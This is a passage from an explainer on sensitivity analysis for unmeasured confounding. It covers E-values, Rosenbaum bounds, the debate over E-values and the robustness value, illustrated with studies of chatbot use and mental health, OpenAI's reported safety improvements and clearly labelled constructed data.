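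The E-value formula needs a risk ratio, but the estimate here is an odds ratio. VanderWeele and Ding use the odds ratio in place of the risk ratio if less than about 15% of people have the outcome. If the outcome is more common, they take the square root of the odds ratio and of its confidence limits. Here, 32.0% of daily users and 25.9% of other participants scored 10 or more, so the square root is needed.

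| Method | Approximate risk ratio | E-value for the estimate | E-value for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the odds ratio as a risk ratio | 1.29 | 1.90 | 1.57 |
| Take the square root | 1.14 | 1.53 | 1.35 |
| Use the 25.9% risk among other participants | 1.20 | 1.69 | 1.45 |
| Convert the difference in mean scores | 1.16 | 1.59 | 1.36 |

The first row is wrong for this study, but anyone who skipped the check on how common the outcome is would have reported it. The square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, and is exact when the two risks are equally far above and below 50%. For example, risks of 60% and 40% give a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 2.25, which is 1.5 squared. VanderWeele (2020), in *Optimal approximate conversions of odds ratios and hazard ratios to risk ratios*, shows that the square root is the best general conversion when the possible risks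 lie symmetrically around 50%. It is too low when both risks are well below 50%. The survey's unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of 1.35, whose square root is 1.16, but the actual risk ratio is 1.24.

The third row uses the risk in the comparison group, $r_0$. Zhang and Yu (1998), in *What's the Relative Risk?*, proposed a correction for common outcomes, and the usual formula is

$$RR \approx \frac{OR}{1 - r_0 + r_0 \times OR}.$$

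*Converting an odds ratio to a range of plausible relative risks* warns that this formula almost always gives biased results for adjusted odds ratios. The main text of Perlis and colleagues' paper also doesn't make clear whether the odds ratio compares daily users with everyone else or only with people who never use AI. That matters little here, because any comparison risk between 20% and 30% gives a risk ratio of about 1.2. An analyst with access to the survey data could avoid the conversions by estimating an adjusted risk ratio directly. Without that access, the figures from the square-root conversion, 1.53 and 1.35, are the more cautious ones to report.

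The fourth row comes from a separate analysis of average scores. Daily users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI (0.55 to 1.62), after the same adjustments. Dividing this difference by the scores' standard deviation, 6.7, gives a standardised difference $d$ of 0.16. VanderWeele and Ding convert that to an approximate risk ratio of $e^{0.91d}$, or 1.16. For the lower limit, they use $e^{0.91d - 1.78s}$, where $s$ is the standard error divided by 6.7. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.27 points, so $s$ is 0.041 and the limit is 1.08. The conversion assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped, which may not be true here because their standard deviation is larger than their average of 6.4.

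Perlis and colleagues' result is therefore fairly fragile. With the square-root conversion, a confounder could explain it if it were 1.53 times as common among daily users as among comparable people and raised the risk of depressive symptoms by the same factor. If both ratios were 1.35, that could be enough to make the confidence interval include 1. The behavioural scientist David Ellis suggested social isolation as a possible confounder in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*.

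Knowing how common a confounder is can change the answer. In a constructed example, 25% of daily users and 20% of comparable people have a history of depression, which triples the risk of current symptoms. The two ratios are 1.25 and 3, which give a bias factor of 1.15. Dividing by it reduces the risk ratio from 1.20 to 1.04 and the lower limit from 1.11 to 0.96, so the interval would include 1. But this bias factor is the worst case for any confounder with those ratios. With the percentages given, the actual distortion is 1.5/1.4, or 1.07, which leaves a risk ratio of 1.12 and a lower limit of 1.03.

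Earlier depression deserves particular attention because its risk ratio with current depression is probably much higher than 1.53. The stronger that link is, the smaller the imbalance between the groups needs to be to explain the result. If people who were already depressed a few months ago were ten times as likely as others to have symptoms at the time of the survey, they would need to be only about 1.23 times as common among daily users to explain a risk ratio of 1.20. Checking only whether any confounder was likely to reach 1.53 on both counts would miss this possibility.

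### OpenAI's reductions of 65% and 80%

Dividing 1 by OpenAI's risk ratios of 0.35 and 0.20 gives 2.86 and 5, so the E-values are

$$2.86 + \sqrt{2.86 \times 1.86} \approx 5.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5 + \sqrt{5 \times 4} \approx 9.5.$$

These E-values are less reassuring than they look beside the 1.53 for daily AI use. Few confounders are five times as common in one group as in the other and also change the risk fivefold. But the groups here are conversations before and after a release, so the first of those two ratios doesn't help rule out confounders.

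Suppose OpenAI introduced a new routing rule on the same day as the updated model. The rule would apply to every conversation after the release and to none before it. Dividing 100% by 0% gives an unlimited $RR_{EU}$. Written another way, the bias factor is

$$B = \frac{RR_{UD}}{1 + (RR_{UD} - 1)/RR_{EU}},$$

and as $RR_{EU}$ grows without limit, $B$ approaches $RR_{UD}$. The routing rule would therefore need only to reduce undesired responses by a factor of 2.9 to account for the whole 65% reduction, or by a factor of 5 to account for the 80%. In other words, the rule could explain the result if it was as effective as OpenAI believed the model to be. Peña (2021), in *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. If an analyst places no limit on the link between confounder and exposure, the data can never rule out a zero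 effect, and the confounder has to shift the probability of the outcome only by as much as the observed difference.

If the rule had been introduced gradually, the effect needed to explain the 65% drop would be only slightly larger. For example, if the rule had already covered a tenth of conversations in the earlier period, it would need to reduce undesired responses by a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.9.

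Several smaller changes could also together account for the reduction. OpenAI listed several measures alongside the new model, including rerouting sensitive conversations, wider access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks in long sessions. If three simultaneous changes each removed 30% of the undesired responses that the others left, the rate would fall to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34% of the original, a reduction of 66% with no contribution from the model. OpenAI has not published estimates of each measure's effect, so this calculation shows only how modest the individual effects could be.

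The E-value of 5.2 understates the danger from anything else launched on the same day, but it is more useful for a change in the mix of users, because severe conversations occur in both periods. For such a change, it can be too pessimistic. In the constructed example of a model that fails six times as often in severe conversations as in mild ones, $RR_{UD}$ is 6. By the bias-factor formula, severe conversations would need to have been at least 4.5 times as common before the update to explain a 65% reduction. In the example, their share actually had to fall fortyfold, from 40% to 1%.

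Analysts can also ask what it would take to shrink an effect without eliminating it. VanderWeele and Ding divide the observed risk ratio by the value of interest before applying the formula. If the update truly reduced undesired responses by 30%, the true risk ratio would be 0.70. Dividing the observed 0.35 by 0.70 gives 0.5, which has an E-value of 3.4. The requirement is again much lower for a simultaneous change, which would only have to halve the undesired responses for a company to report a 65% reduction when the update's true effect was 30%.

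The same calculation applies to claims that a product does no harm. In a study of antidepressants in pregnancy, the risk ratio for heart defects in infants was 1.06 (0.93 to 1.22), close to no effect. VanderWeele and Ding calculated that a confounder associated with both antidepressant use and heart defects by risk ratios of 1.5 each could have hidden a true increase of 20%. A company that finds no rise in distress after launching a feature could likewise calculate how large an increase a confounder of a given strength could have hidden.

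Without confidence intervals for the traffic reductions, nobody outside OpenAI can compute the second E-value. The intervals matter because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of a million messages would contain only about 100. In two hypothetical examples with the same risk ratio of 0.35, the second E-value varies widely with sample size. If graders found 20 undesired responses among 1,000 before the update and 7 among 1,000 afterwards, the upper confidence limit would be 0.82 and the second E-value would be 1.7. If they found 2,000 among 100,000 before and 700 among 100,000 afterwards, the upper limit would be 0.38 and the second E-value would be 4.7.

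## Computing Rosenbaum bounds for matched users

Anyone can compute an E-value from a published risk ratio. Analysts who hold individual records can also match each exposed user with a similar unexposed one and compute Rosenbaum bounds, which Paul Rosenbaum introduced in 1987. The bounds show how much the chances of exposure within a pair would have to differ before hidden bias and chance together could explain the result.

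### Matching users

Suppose a company's chatbot has an optional memory feature, which lets it draw on a person's earlier conversations, and the company wants to know whether the feature makes people emotionally reliant. It takes 1,000 users who turned the feature on in March. It pairs each with someone who left it off but has the same age group, country and subscription, used the chatbot about as much in February, and showed no signs of reliance then. All of these variables were measured before the exposure. The company then uses a classifier to look for signs of reliance in both users' conversations over the next three months.

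| Constructed data: who showed signs of reliance | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both users | 50 |
| Only the user with memory on | 130 |
| Only the user with memory off | 70 |
| Neither user | 750 |

Exact matches are hard to find on more than a few variables, so analysts often match on a propensity score instead, which is a person's estimated probability of exposure given everything in the records. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, did this for Reddit users who wrote about their Replika, a companion chatbot. They estimated the score from people's posting activity, vocabulary and earlier expressions of distress and grief. They divided the scores into 100 bands rather than forming pairs, and compared Replika users with others in the 70 bands that had enough of both. Matching reduced the largest difference between the groups on any recorded characteristic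 from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations, just under their limit of 0.25. The final comparison covered 1,984 of the 3,451 Replika users they identified, so its results may not apply to the rest.

In the memory example, one user in a pair may still have turned the feature on because they already thought of the chatbot as a friend, a view that none of the matching variables capture.

### Gamma and the coin flip

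If matching had captured everything relevant, a coin flip might as well have decided which member of each pair turned memory on. Gamma (Γ) measures the departure from that ideal. It is the most by which the odds of exposure may differ between two matched people because of something unmeasured. If their odds of turning memory on are $o_1$ and $o_2$, the assumption is

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{o_1}{o_2} \le \Gamma.$$

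Given that exactly one of the two turned it on, the probability that the first person did so is $o_1/(o_1+o_2)$. The largest possible value is Γ/(1 + Γ), which occurs when $o_1$ is Γ times $o_2$. If Γ is 1, the probability is one half. A Γ of 2 allows any probability from one third to two thirds, and a Γ of 3 allows any from one quarter to three quarters.

### The worst-case p-value

Suppose the memory feature has no effect on anyone. The same people would then have shown signs of reliance whichever member of the pair had turned it on. Pairs in which both or neither showed signs would look the same either way, so we drop them and use only the 200 discordant pairs, in which exactly one person showed signs.

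In each of these pairs, the chance that the reliant person is also the memory user is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The worst case is that hidden bias pushes every pair that far in the same direction. The number of pairs in which the memory user is the reliant one then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 200 flips of a biased coin. The worst-case p-value is the probability of 130 or more:

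$$p_{\max} = \sum_{k=130}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{200-k}.$$

When Γ is 1, this is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes.

| Γ | Largest chance that the reliant person is the memory user | Worst-case p-value (constructed data) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.000013 |
| 1.25 | 55.6% | 0.004 |
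| 1.4 | 58.3% | 0.032 |
| 1.44 | 59.0% | 0.049 |
| 1.5 | 60.0% | 0.084 |

The p-value passes 0.05 just above a Γ of 1.44. Heng and Small (2020) call this crossing point the "sensitivity value" in *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions*. The result looked overwhelming at Γ = 1, but it could lose significance if hidden differences turned a 50–50 chance of treatment into one of about 59–41.

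The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is much harder to attribute to hidden bias. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) revisits a 1964 study by E. Cuyler Hammond that matched 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers. In 122 pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those pairs he was the smoker. The binomial formula gives a crossing point just under 5.5, and a normal approximation gives the 5.59 that the paper reports.

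### Translating Gamma into two strengths

Γ limits only the link between the hidden factor and exposure. The worst case assumes that the factor also predicts the outcome almost perfectly, so that in every discordant pair the person with the higher odds of exposure is the one who became reliant. Few real confounders predict an outcome that well, so Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber showed how to express the same Γ as a combination of two strengths, that of the factor's link to exposure and that of its link to the outcome.

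Consider a discordant pair in which one person is lonely and the other is not. Loneliness multiplies the odds of turning memory on by λ (lambda) and the odds of being the reliant one by δ (delta). The lonely person is then the memory user with probability λ/(1 + λ) and the reliant one with probability δ/(1 + δ). If memory has no effect, these two events are independent. The memory user is the reliant one if the lonely person is both, or if the other person is both. Multiplying the probabilities and taking the odds gives

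$$\Gamma = \frac{\lambda\delta + 1}{\lambda + \delta}.$$

For the crossing point of 1.44, these combinations are equivalent:

| Multiplies the odds of turning memory on by (λ) | Multiplies the odds of being the reliant one by (δ) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.44 |

Loneliness could thus explain the result if it doubled the odds of using memory and multiplied the odds of reliance by about 3.4. People who want a companion may well seek out a feature that remembers them, so neither figure seems far-fetched.

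The software described in Rosenbaum's *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Multiple Outcomes* includes a function called "amplify" for this translation. In one of its examples, a Γ of 2.2 corresponds to strengths of 3 and 7, or of 5 and 3.57. If the outcome is a score, δ is the odds that the exposed person has the higher score in the pair for reasons other than the exposure.

### How pessimistic is the worst case?

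In the constructed example of lonely users, the chatbot had no effect on depression, so we can compare the worst case with the actual bias. Lonely people had six times the odds of being daily users, so an analyst who paired daily with occasional users without knowing who was lonely would need a Γ of 6 to cover the difference. A Γ of 6 allows for up to six pairs in which only the daily user is depressed for every pair in which only the occasional user is. But loneliness multiplied the odds of depression by only 3.9, so the ratio would be about 2.4 to 1 among pairs in which exactly one person was lonely. Loneliness creates no bias in the remaining pairs, which would bring the overall ratio down to 1.73 to 1.

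Lin and colleagues relax the worst case by making the hidden factor partly random. The standard calculation assumes that in every discordant pair the man who died carried Fisher's gene and the other did not. If the man who died carried it with a probability of at most 90%, and the other with a probability of at least 10%, the crossing point for Hammond's data rises from 5.59 to 14.45. A less restrictive version gives 8.84. This approach adds a second assumption that cannot be checked against the data, and the results are very sensitive to it. An analyst who reports only the higher number should expect readers to ask for a justification of the 90% limit.

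For yes-or-no outcomes, Hasegawa and Small (2017) prove in *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* that Γ can refer to the average bias across discordant pairs instead of the largest. This reading is less strict and needs no new calculation. In the memory example, the result stands even if a few users were almost certain to turn the feature on, as long as the chance that the reliant person was the memory user averaged no more than 59% over the 200 pairs.

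They apply this to a study of 699 drivers who had crashed, which compared each driver's phone use in the ten minutes before the crash with their use in a ten-minute window on an earlier day. Comparing people with themselves rules out confounding by fixed traits such as recklessness. But some drivers may not have been driving during the earlier window, and a person who uses a phone only in the car would then always appear to be on the phone before the crash and never in the comparison window. No finite Γ covers such a driver, although the average bias over all drivers can still be moderate. The crossing point depended heavily on the choice of comparison window, ranging from 2.40 for each driver's busiest recent phone day to 5.53 for the same time a week earlier.

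A single Γ for everyone can also be too cautious when the hidden factor affects exposure more in some groups than in others. Heng and Small show that if its effect on the log odds of exposure is half as strong among, say, younger users as among older ones, a Γ of 2 for the older users implies a Γ of only 1.41 for the younger.

### Larger logs and design sensitivity

A company with millions of users could easily collect more pairs. Throughout the table below, the memory user is the reliant one in 65% of discordant pairs.

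| Discordant pairs (constructed) | Memory user is the reliant one | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 130 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 1,300 | 1.72 |
| 20,000 | 13,000 | 1.81 |
| No limit | 65% | 1.86 |

With 20,000 pairs, the ordinary p-value has almost 400 zeros after the decimal point, but the crossing point has risen only from 1.44 to 1.81. More pairs cannot raise it above 130/70, or 1.86, because at that Γ the expected proportion is 65% even if memory has no effect.

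Statisticians call this kind of ceiling the design sensitivity. It is defined for a study with a real effect and no hidden bias. As the sample grows, the probability of rejecting the hypothesis of no effect approaches 1 at any Γ below the design sensitivity and 0 at any Γ above it. The design sensitivity depends on the size of the effect, the noise in the outcome and the choice of test. For matched pairs, analysts can calculate it from a formula, but according to *Tilted sensitivity analysis in matched observational studies* (2025), they must usually find it by simulation when they match each exposed person with several others.

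A sharper comparison can raise the ceiling. Suppose that in 100 of the 200 discordant pairs, the memory user turned the feature on but hardly used it, and that this person is the reliant one in 55 of those pairs. In the other 100 pairs, the memory user used the feature daily and is the reliant one in 75. Dropping the first group raises the ceiling from 1.86 to 3 and the crossing point from 1.44 to just over 2, despite the loss of half the data. The gain is real only if the daily users are no more self-selected than the rest. If they were much lonelier to begin with, the sharper comparison would increase the hidden bias as well as the amount of bias the result can withstand.

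The other way is to use a better test, which matters most for outcomes measured on a scale, such as a depression score. The usual choice is Wilcoxon's signed rank test, which ranks the pairs by the size of the difference between the two people's scores and adds up the ranks of the pairs in which the exposed person scored higher. For the worst case, the analyst again gives each pair a chance of Γ/(1 + Γ) that the exposed person scores higher. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) uses these bounds to check an evaluation of an AI-guided support programme for students.

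Wilcoxon's test works well in experiments but often exaggerates how sensitive observational results are to hidden bias. Rosenbaum (2012), in *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study*, considers an effect of half a standard deviation with normally distributed noise. Wilcoxon's test then has a design sensitivity of 3.17, compared with 4.97 for a test that uses only the third of pairs with the largest differences and counts how often the exposed person scored higher. A slight bias could easily produce small differences within a pair, so ignoring them leaves evidence that is harder to attribute to bias.

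He illustrates this with 344 pairs of ovarian cancer patients, matched on 36 variables. In each pair, a medical oncologist had treated one patient and a gynaecological oncologist the other. The medical oncologists gave more chemotherapy, and their patients had more weeks of side effects but lived no longer. For side effects in the first year, Wilcoxon's test gave a worst-case p-value of 0.13 at a Γ of 1.6. At the same Γ, a test that combines two alternatives and corrects for having tried both gave 0.004, and its worst-case p-value stayed below 0.05 up to a Γ of 1.96. The correction is needed because an analyst who tries several tests and reports only the most favourable one will overstate how robust the result is.

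### Rosenbaum bounds or an E-value?

Rosenbaum bounds and E-values can give quite different numbers for the same data. In the memory example, 180 of the 1,000 memory users showed signs of reliance, compared with 120 of the 1,000 others. The risk ratio is 1.5, with a lower 95% limit of about 1.24, so the E-values are 2.37 for the estimate and 1.79 for the limit. The crossing point of 1.44 corresponds to two equal strengths of 2.48. This higher figure doesn't mean the result is stronger under Rosenbaum bounds, because their strengths are ratios of odds, while the E-value uses ratios of probabilities. The worst-case p-value here also comes from a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a 95% interval.

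Rosenbaum bounds and E-values also address different claims. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes Rosenbaum's method as working best for matched studies that test whether the exposure had no effect on any individual. Rejecting that hypothesis does not show how large the average effect is. A feature that made some people more reliant and others less so could have an average effect of zero and still affect many users. The E-value starts from an estimated risk ratio, so it relates more directly to how much risk changed in the group as a whole.

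Rosenbaum bounds are the better choice when an analyst has matched records, wants to account for chance and hidden bias in a single calculation, or has a continuous outcome, which would need a rough conversion to a risk ratio before an E-value could be computed. An E-value is more practical for an outsider checking a published estimate, or for an analysis that used regression instead of matched pairs. But outsiders can compute the bounds for a yes-or-no outcome if the company publishes the two counts of discordant pairs, which reveal nothing about any individual.

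Γ has little meaning for a comparison of conversations before and after a model release. The date alone determines which model answers, so there is no random assignment for hidden differences to bias.

### Three ways to misread the result

**Poor matches.** Rosenbaum's original argument assumes that the two people in a pair have identical recorded characteristics. Li (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Flexible Matched Designs*, warns that the analysis may be invalid otherwise, but shows that the same calculation still works with imperfect matches if Γ covers recorded differences as well as unrecorded ones. If leftover differences in age and past use already shifted the odds within the memory pairs by a factor of 1.2, unmeasured factors would need to multiply those odds by only another 1.2 to reach 1.44.

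**Repeated conversations.** The binomial formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the company had paired conversations instead of people, and the 200 discordant pairs came from 20 pairs of users with ten near-identical conversations each. The evidence would then amount to 13 pairs out of 20, which gives a p-value of 0.13 even with no hidden bias. Reducing each person's conversations to a single outcome, and using each person in only one pair, prevents this.

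No fixed value of Γ, such as 2, separates robust results from fragile ones. The crossing point depends partly on the test. In the ovarian cancer data, it is below 2 with one test, but with a version of Rosenbaum's combined test that gave more weight to the largest differences, the upper bound on the p-value stayed below 0.05 even at a Γ of 3.7. The plausible amount of bias also varies between comparisons. If a staged rollout had given memory to some accounts and not others almost at random, a crossing point of 1.3 could be reassuring. When people choose a feature because of how they feel about the chatbot, their odds of using it may differ by far more than a factor of 2.

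## Judging whether confounding that strong is plausible

An E-value of 2.5 or a crossing point of 1.44 is only a threshold. To judge whether a result is fragile, an analyst has to compare the threshold with confounders that could plausibly be present, and these differ by subject. VanderWeele and colleagues point out that an E-value of 2 may be better evidence in a study of deaths from all causes than in a study of suicide. Few factors double a person's overall risk of death, but several known factors multiply the risk of suicide by 5 or even 10. An E-value that would be reassuring in other studies may therefore be weak support for a claim that a chatbot affects self-harm.

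### The dispute over E-values

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) objected in *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies* that the E-value rises almost in a straight line with the risk ratio, and so adds no information to it. For risk ratios above about 1.5, the E-value is indeed close to double the risk ratio, minus 0.5. For a risk ratio of 5, this approximation gives 9.5, and the exact E-value is 9.47. Two studies with the same risk ratio get the same E-value even if one adjusted for thirty well-chosen confounders and the other for none.

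The epidemiologist Sander Greenland added that the calculation ignores everything known about the confounders, including how common they are. Charles Poole and Jay Kaufman also wrote critical commentaries, Kaufman's titled *Cynical epidemiology*. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) reports that the critics agree the E-value can mislead because it merely transforms the risk ratio.

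VanderWeele and colleagues accept that the E-value is a transformation of the risk ratio, but think it a useful one. Their example is a pair of studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, one with a confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.33 and the other from 1.12 to 1.24. Most readers would treat the two as similar evidence. The E-values for the lower limits, which few people could work out in their heads, are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders as strong as 1.49 are considerably rarer than those as strong as 1.24.

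In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) respond to the criticism that the E-value ignores context. They reply that it was never "context-free", since they and their co-authors had always said that its meaning depends on the exposure, the outcome and the confounders already adjusted for, and had declined to set cut-offs for large and small values. They also argue that the usual alternative to an E-value is no assessment of confounding at all.

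The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how people use a number that is so easy to compute. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) examined this in 87 papers published by the end of 2018. These papers reported 516 E-values for their own data, and the study recorded each paper's conclusions about confounding.

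| Conclusion about confounding | Number of E-values | Median E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to affect the result | 43 | 1.88 |
| Unlikely to affect the result | 348 | 1.82 |
| No comment | 125 | 2.02 |

If researchers had used E-values to decide which results were safe, the second median should be well above the first, but it is slightly lower. Only 14 of the 87 papers concluded that confounding probably threatened at least one of their main findings, and only 19 compared their E-values with the confounders expected in their field. Blum and colleagues worry that automatic calculation will lead researchers to handle confounding less well.

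Discussion of unmeasured confounding was already poor without E-values. For 69 of the papers, the survey included a comparison paper from the same journal issue that had not calculated E-values, and 52 of those 69 did not comment on unmeasured confounding. VanderWeele and Mathur also note that the E-values for confidence limits were higher, as expected, where researchers dismissed confounding (median 1.49) than where they did not (1.28). But at least a quarter of the studies that dismissed it had an E-value of 1 for the limit, so their results were compatible with no effect even before considering confounding. The survey therefore supports both the critics' concerns about how researchers use E-values and the defenders' point that researchers often neglect confounding without them.

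Some researchers have since judged their own E-values against the survey. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026), a study of pollution and mortality, reports E-values of 1.35 to 1.49 for its subgroups and calls them ["comparable to those reported in other observational studies"].

The E-values in that pollution study are typical, but that is little reassurance, because they are lower than the survey's median of 1.88 for results that researchers themselves thought confounding had probably affected.

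### Too optimistic and too pessimistic

Ioannidis and his co-authors worried that dozens of weak confounders could together explain away a result even when its E-value is large. Greenland worried about overestimating the remaining confounding, because adjusting for age and sex also removes much of the influence of unrecorded factors related to them. Sjölander and Greenland show that both concerns can be valid for the same data.

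One study used Swedish records of 288,253 cancer patients to examine whether anti-inflammatory painkillers were associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. The records contained 14 possible confounders, and the study assumed for the exercise that there were no others. Adjusting for all 14 gave a risk ratio of 1.15, which the study took as the true value. It then treated some or all of the 14 as if they were unmeasured.

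With no adjustment, the risk ratio was 1.24, the bias was only 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. Yet the two ratios in the bias-factor formula, computed for the 14 confounders together, were 9.93 and 261, which allowed a true risk ratio as low as 0.13. The ratios are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of 14 traits, which hardly any patients have. After adjustment for the five most influential confounders, the bias was below 1%, but the formula still allowed a true risk ratio as low as 0.70.

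An analyst judging an E-value of 1.79 may be too confident if they imagine one weak confounder at a time, or far too worried if they imagine every confounder at its most extreme. Sjölander and Greenland consider E-values useful mainly when the concern is a single known confounder. VanderWeele and colleagues advise researchers to look for other data if unmeasured confounders could plausibly raise the risk fivefold after adjustment. The Swedish example suggests that researchers who follow this advice would sometimes discard estimates that are nearly right.

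Confounding can also inflate the E-value, making a more biased result look more robust. Barrette, Higuera and Wherry (2024), in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*, simulated treatments with a true risk ratio of about 1.07 and found that the more biased estimates tended to have larger E-values. In the unadjusted analyses, for example, the typical estimate rose from 1.11 to 1.155 as the confounders became more closely correlated, which raises the E-value from 1.46 to 1.58.

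### Comparing the threshold with known confounders

*Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* says the main difficulty in sensitivity analysis is choosing a plausible strength for unobserved confounding. To help with this, analysts usually use benchmarking, which compares the strength required with the strength of measured factors.

Zhang and Small offer the simplest version, which needs only a published confidence interval. The reader takes the limit nearer to no effect and asks whether unmeasured factors could produce a difference of that size. In one study, pregnant women who consumed moderate amounts of caffeine were 2.3 times as likely as women who consumed none to have a baby of low birth weight (confidence interval 1.1 to 5.2). Hidden differences that raised the risk by a factor of only 1.1 would be enough to put the result in doubt, even though the E-value for the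 estimate is 4.0. The study had no data on some possible sources of such differences, such as cocaine use. In a later trial, researchers randomly assigned coffee drinkers to switch to decaffeinated coffee or carry on as before, and found no effect on birth weight.

A measured factor can help a reader judge whether the required difference is large. Zhang and Small use a study in which women who had lost a sibling while growing up completed 0.52 fewer years of education than other women (0.34 to 0.70). The study did not record whether the sibling who died had a disability, which might have affected both the death and the surviving sister's schooling. It did record whether the mother had given birth as a teenager, which was associated with 0.23 fewer years of education.

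If a sibling's disability reduces schooling by no more than that, it would account for at most 0.23 of the 0.52 years, even if every sibling who died had been disabled and no other sibling had. The conclusion is less secure after allowing for chance, because the interval for teenage motherhood extends to 0.38 years and overlaps the interval for a sibling's death, which begins at 0.34. The comparison is valid only for a standard linear regression without interactions.

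The same reasoning applies to the 1.08-point difference in depression scores (0.55 to 1.62) that Perlis and colleagues found between daily AI users and people who never used AI. Suppose, for illustration, that people with a history of depression score 5 points higher than otherwise similar people. If such a history were 11 percentage points more common among daily users, this would account for 0.55 points of the difference, enough for the interval to reach zero. A gap of 22 percentage points would account for the whole difference.

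For a risk ratio, the analyst can apply the bias-factor formula to measured and suspected confounders. In the hypothetical example below, a company adjusts for age, employment and income and finds that daily users are 1.40 times as likely to be depressed (1.25 to 1.57). The E-values are 2.15 for the estimate and 1.81 for the lower limit.

| Constructed data | How much more common among daily users | How much it multiplies the risk | Bias factor |
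|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.11 |
| Unemployed | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.12 |
| Low income | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| Lonely (not recorded; ratios from earlier studies) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.29 |

An additional confounder as strong as any of the three recorded ones could not bring even the lower limit down to 1. Loneliness could, because dividing by 1.29 reduces the estimate to 1.09 and the lower limit to 0.97. Unemployment raises the risk by a larger factor than loneliness would need to, but it is spread too evenly across the groups being compared to change the estimate much.

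VanderWeele and Mathur recommend both comparisons, with measured covariates and with published associations for the suspected confounder. They warn that published associations vary between populations and depend on what else each study adjusted for. If adjusting for the company's data on age and employment already removes part of the confounding by loneliness, an unadjusted figure from another study will overstate the confounding that remains.

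A benchmark can also come from usage data. If conversations shifted by as much as the 2.5-fold worst case that Williams and colleagues found, OpenAI's reported 65% reduction would shrink to about 12%, and the 80% reduction for emotional reliance would shrink to 50%. This benchmark does not cover other changes made at the same time, such as a new routing rule.

The threshold and the benchmark must be on the same scale. *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) compares an E-value of 1.96 with the share of variation that age and body mass index explain, which is at most 0.108. It concludes that the result is robust to confounding stronger than any measured factor. Every study would pass that test, because an E-value is always at least 1 and a share can't exceed 1. The paper also gives a higher E-value for the confidence limit, 2.18, than for the estimate,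 which is impossible if the limit is the one nearer to no effect.

### The robustness value

Analysts usually study outcomes such as loneliness scores with linear regression, where the natural measure of a confounder's strength is the share of variation it explains. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) introduced the robustness value for this setting in *Making sense of sensitivity*. It is the share of variation that a confounder must explain in both the exposure and the outcome to reduce the estimate to zero, counting only variation that the recorded covariates (and, for the outcome, the exposure) do not already explain.

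The calculation needs two numbers from the regression output. One is the t-statistic, $t$, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. The other is the degrees of freedom, $df$, which is roughly the number of people when the sample is large. Let $f = |t|/\sqrt{df}$. A confounder that explains a share $R^2_D$ of the leftover variation in the exposure and $R^2_Y$ of that in the outcome can eliminate the estimate if

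$$R^2_Y \times \frac{R^2_D}{1-R^2_D} \ge f^2.$$

Setting both shares equal to the robustness value, $RV$, gives $RV^2/(1-RV) = f^2$, and therefore

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right).$$

Suppose a company regresses a wellbeing score on daily use for a million users and gets a t-statistic of 20. The p-value has 88 zeros after the decimal point. But $f$ is 20/1,000, or 0.02, and the robustness value is only about 2%. The same t-statistic means something quite different in a smaller study:

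| Degrees of freedom (constructed, t = 20) | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

A share of 2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, so a confounder correlated that strongly with both daily use and wellbeing would be enough. A confounder that explained all the leftover variation in wellbeing would need to explain only 0.04% of the variation in use.

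The published interval for Perlis and colleagues' difference of 1.08 points implies a t-statistic of about 4. Treating their analysis as an ordinary regression on 20,847 people gives a robustness value of about 2.7%. Subtracting 1.96 from the t-statistic first gives about 1.4%, the confounding needed to bring zero into the confidence interval. If earlier depression explained a quarter of the leftover variation in current symptoms, it would need to explain only 0.3% of the variation in daily use to remove the whole difference.

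Cinelli and Hazlett show how knowledge of what determined exposure can justify a benchmark. They use a survey in Darfur that examined whether people injured in attacks on their villages came to favour peace more. Within a village, bombs and raiders struck almost indiscriminately, except that the raiders singled out women for sexual violence. A researcher can therefore argue that no unrecorded trait predicted injury as well as gender did. Researchers studying chatbot use would find it hard to argue the same about age or country, because people may decide how much to use a chatbot partly based on how they feel.

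### When benchmarks mislead

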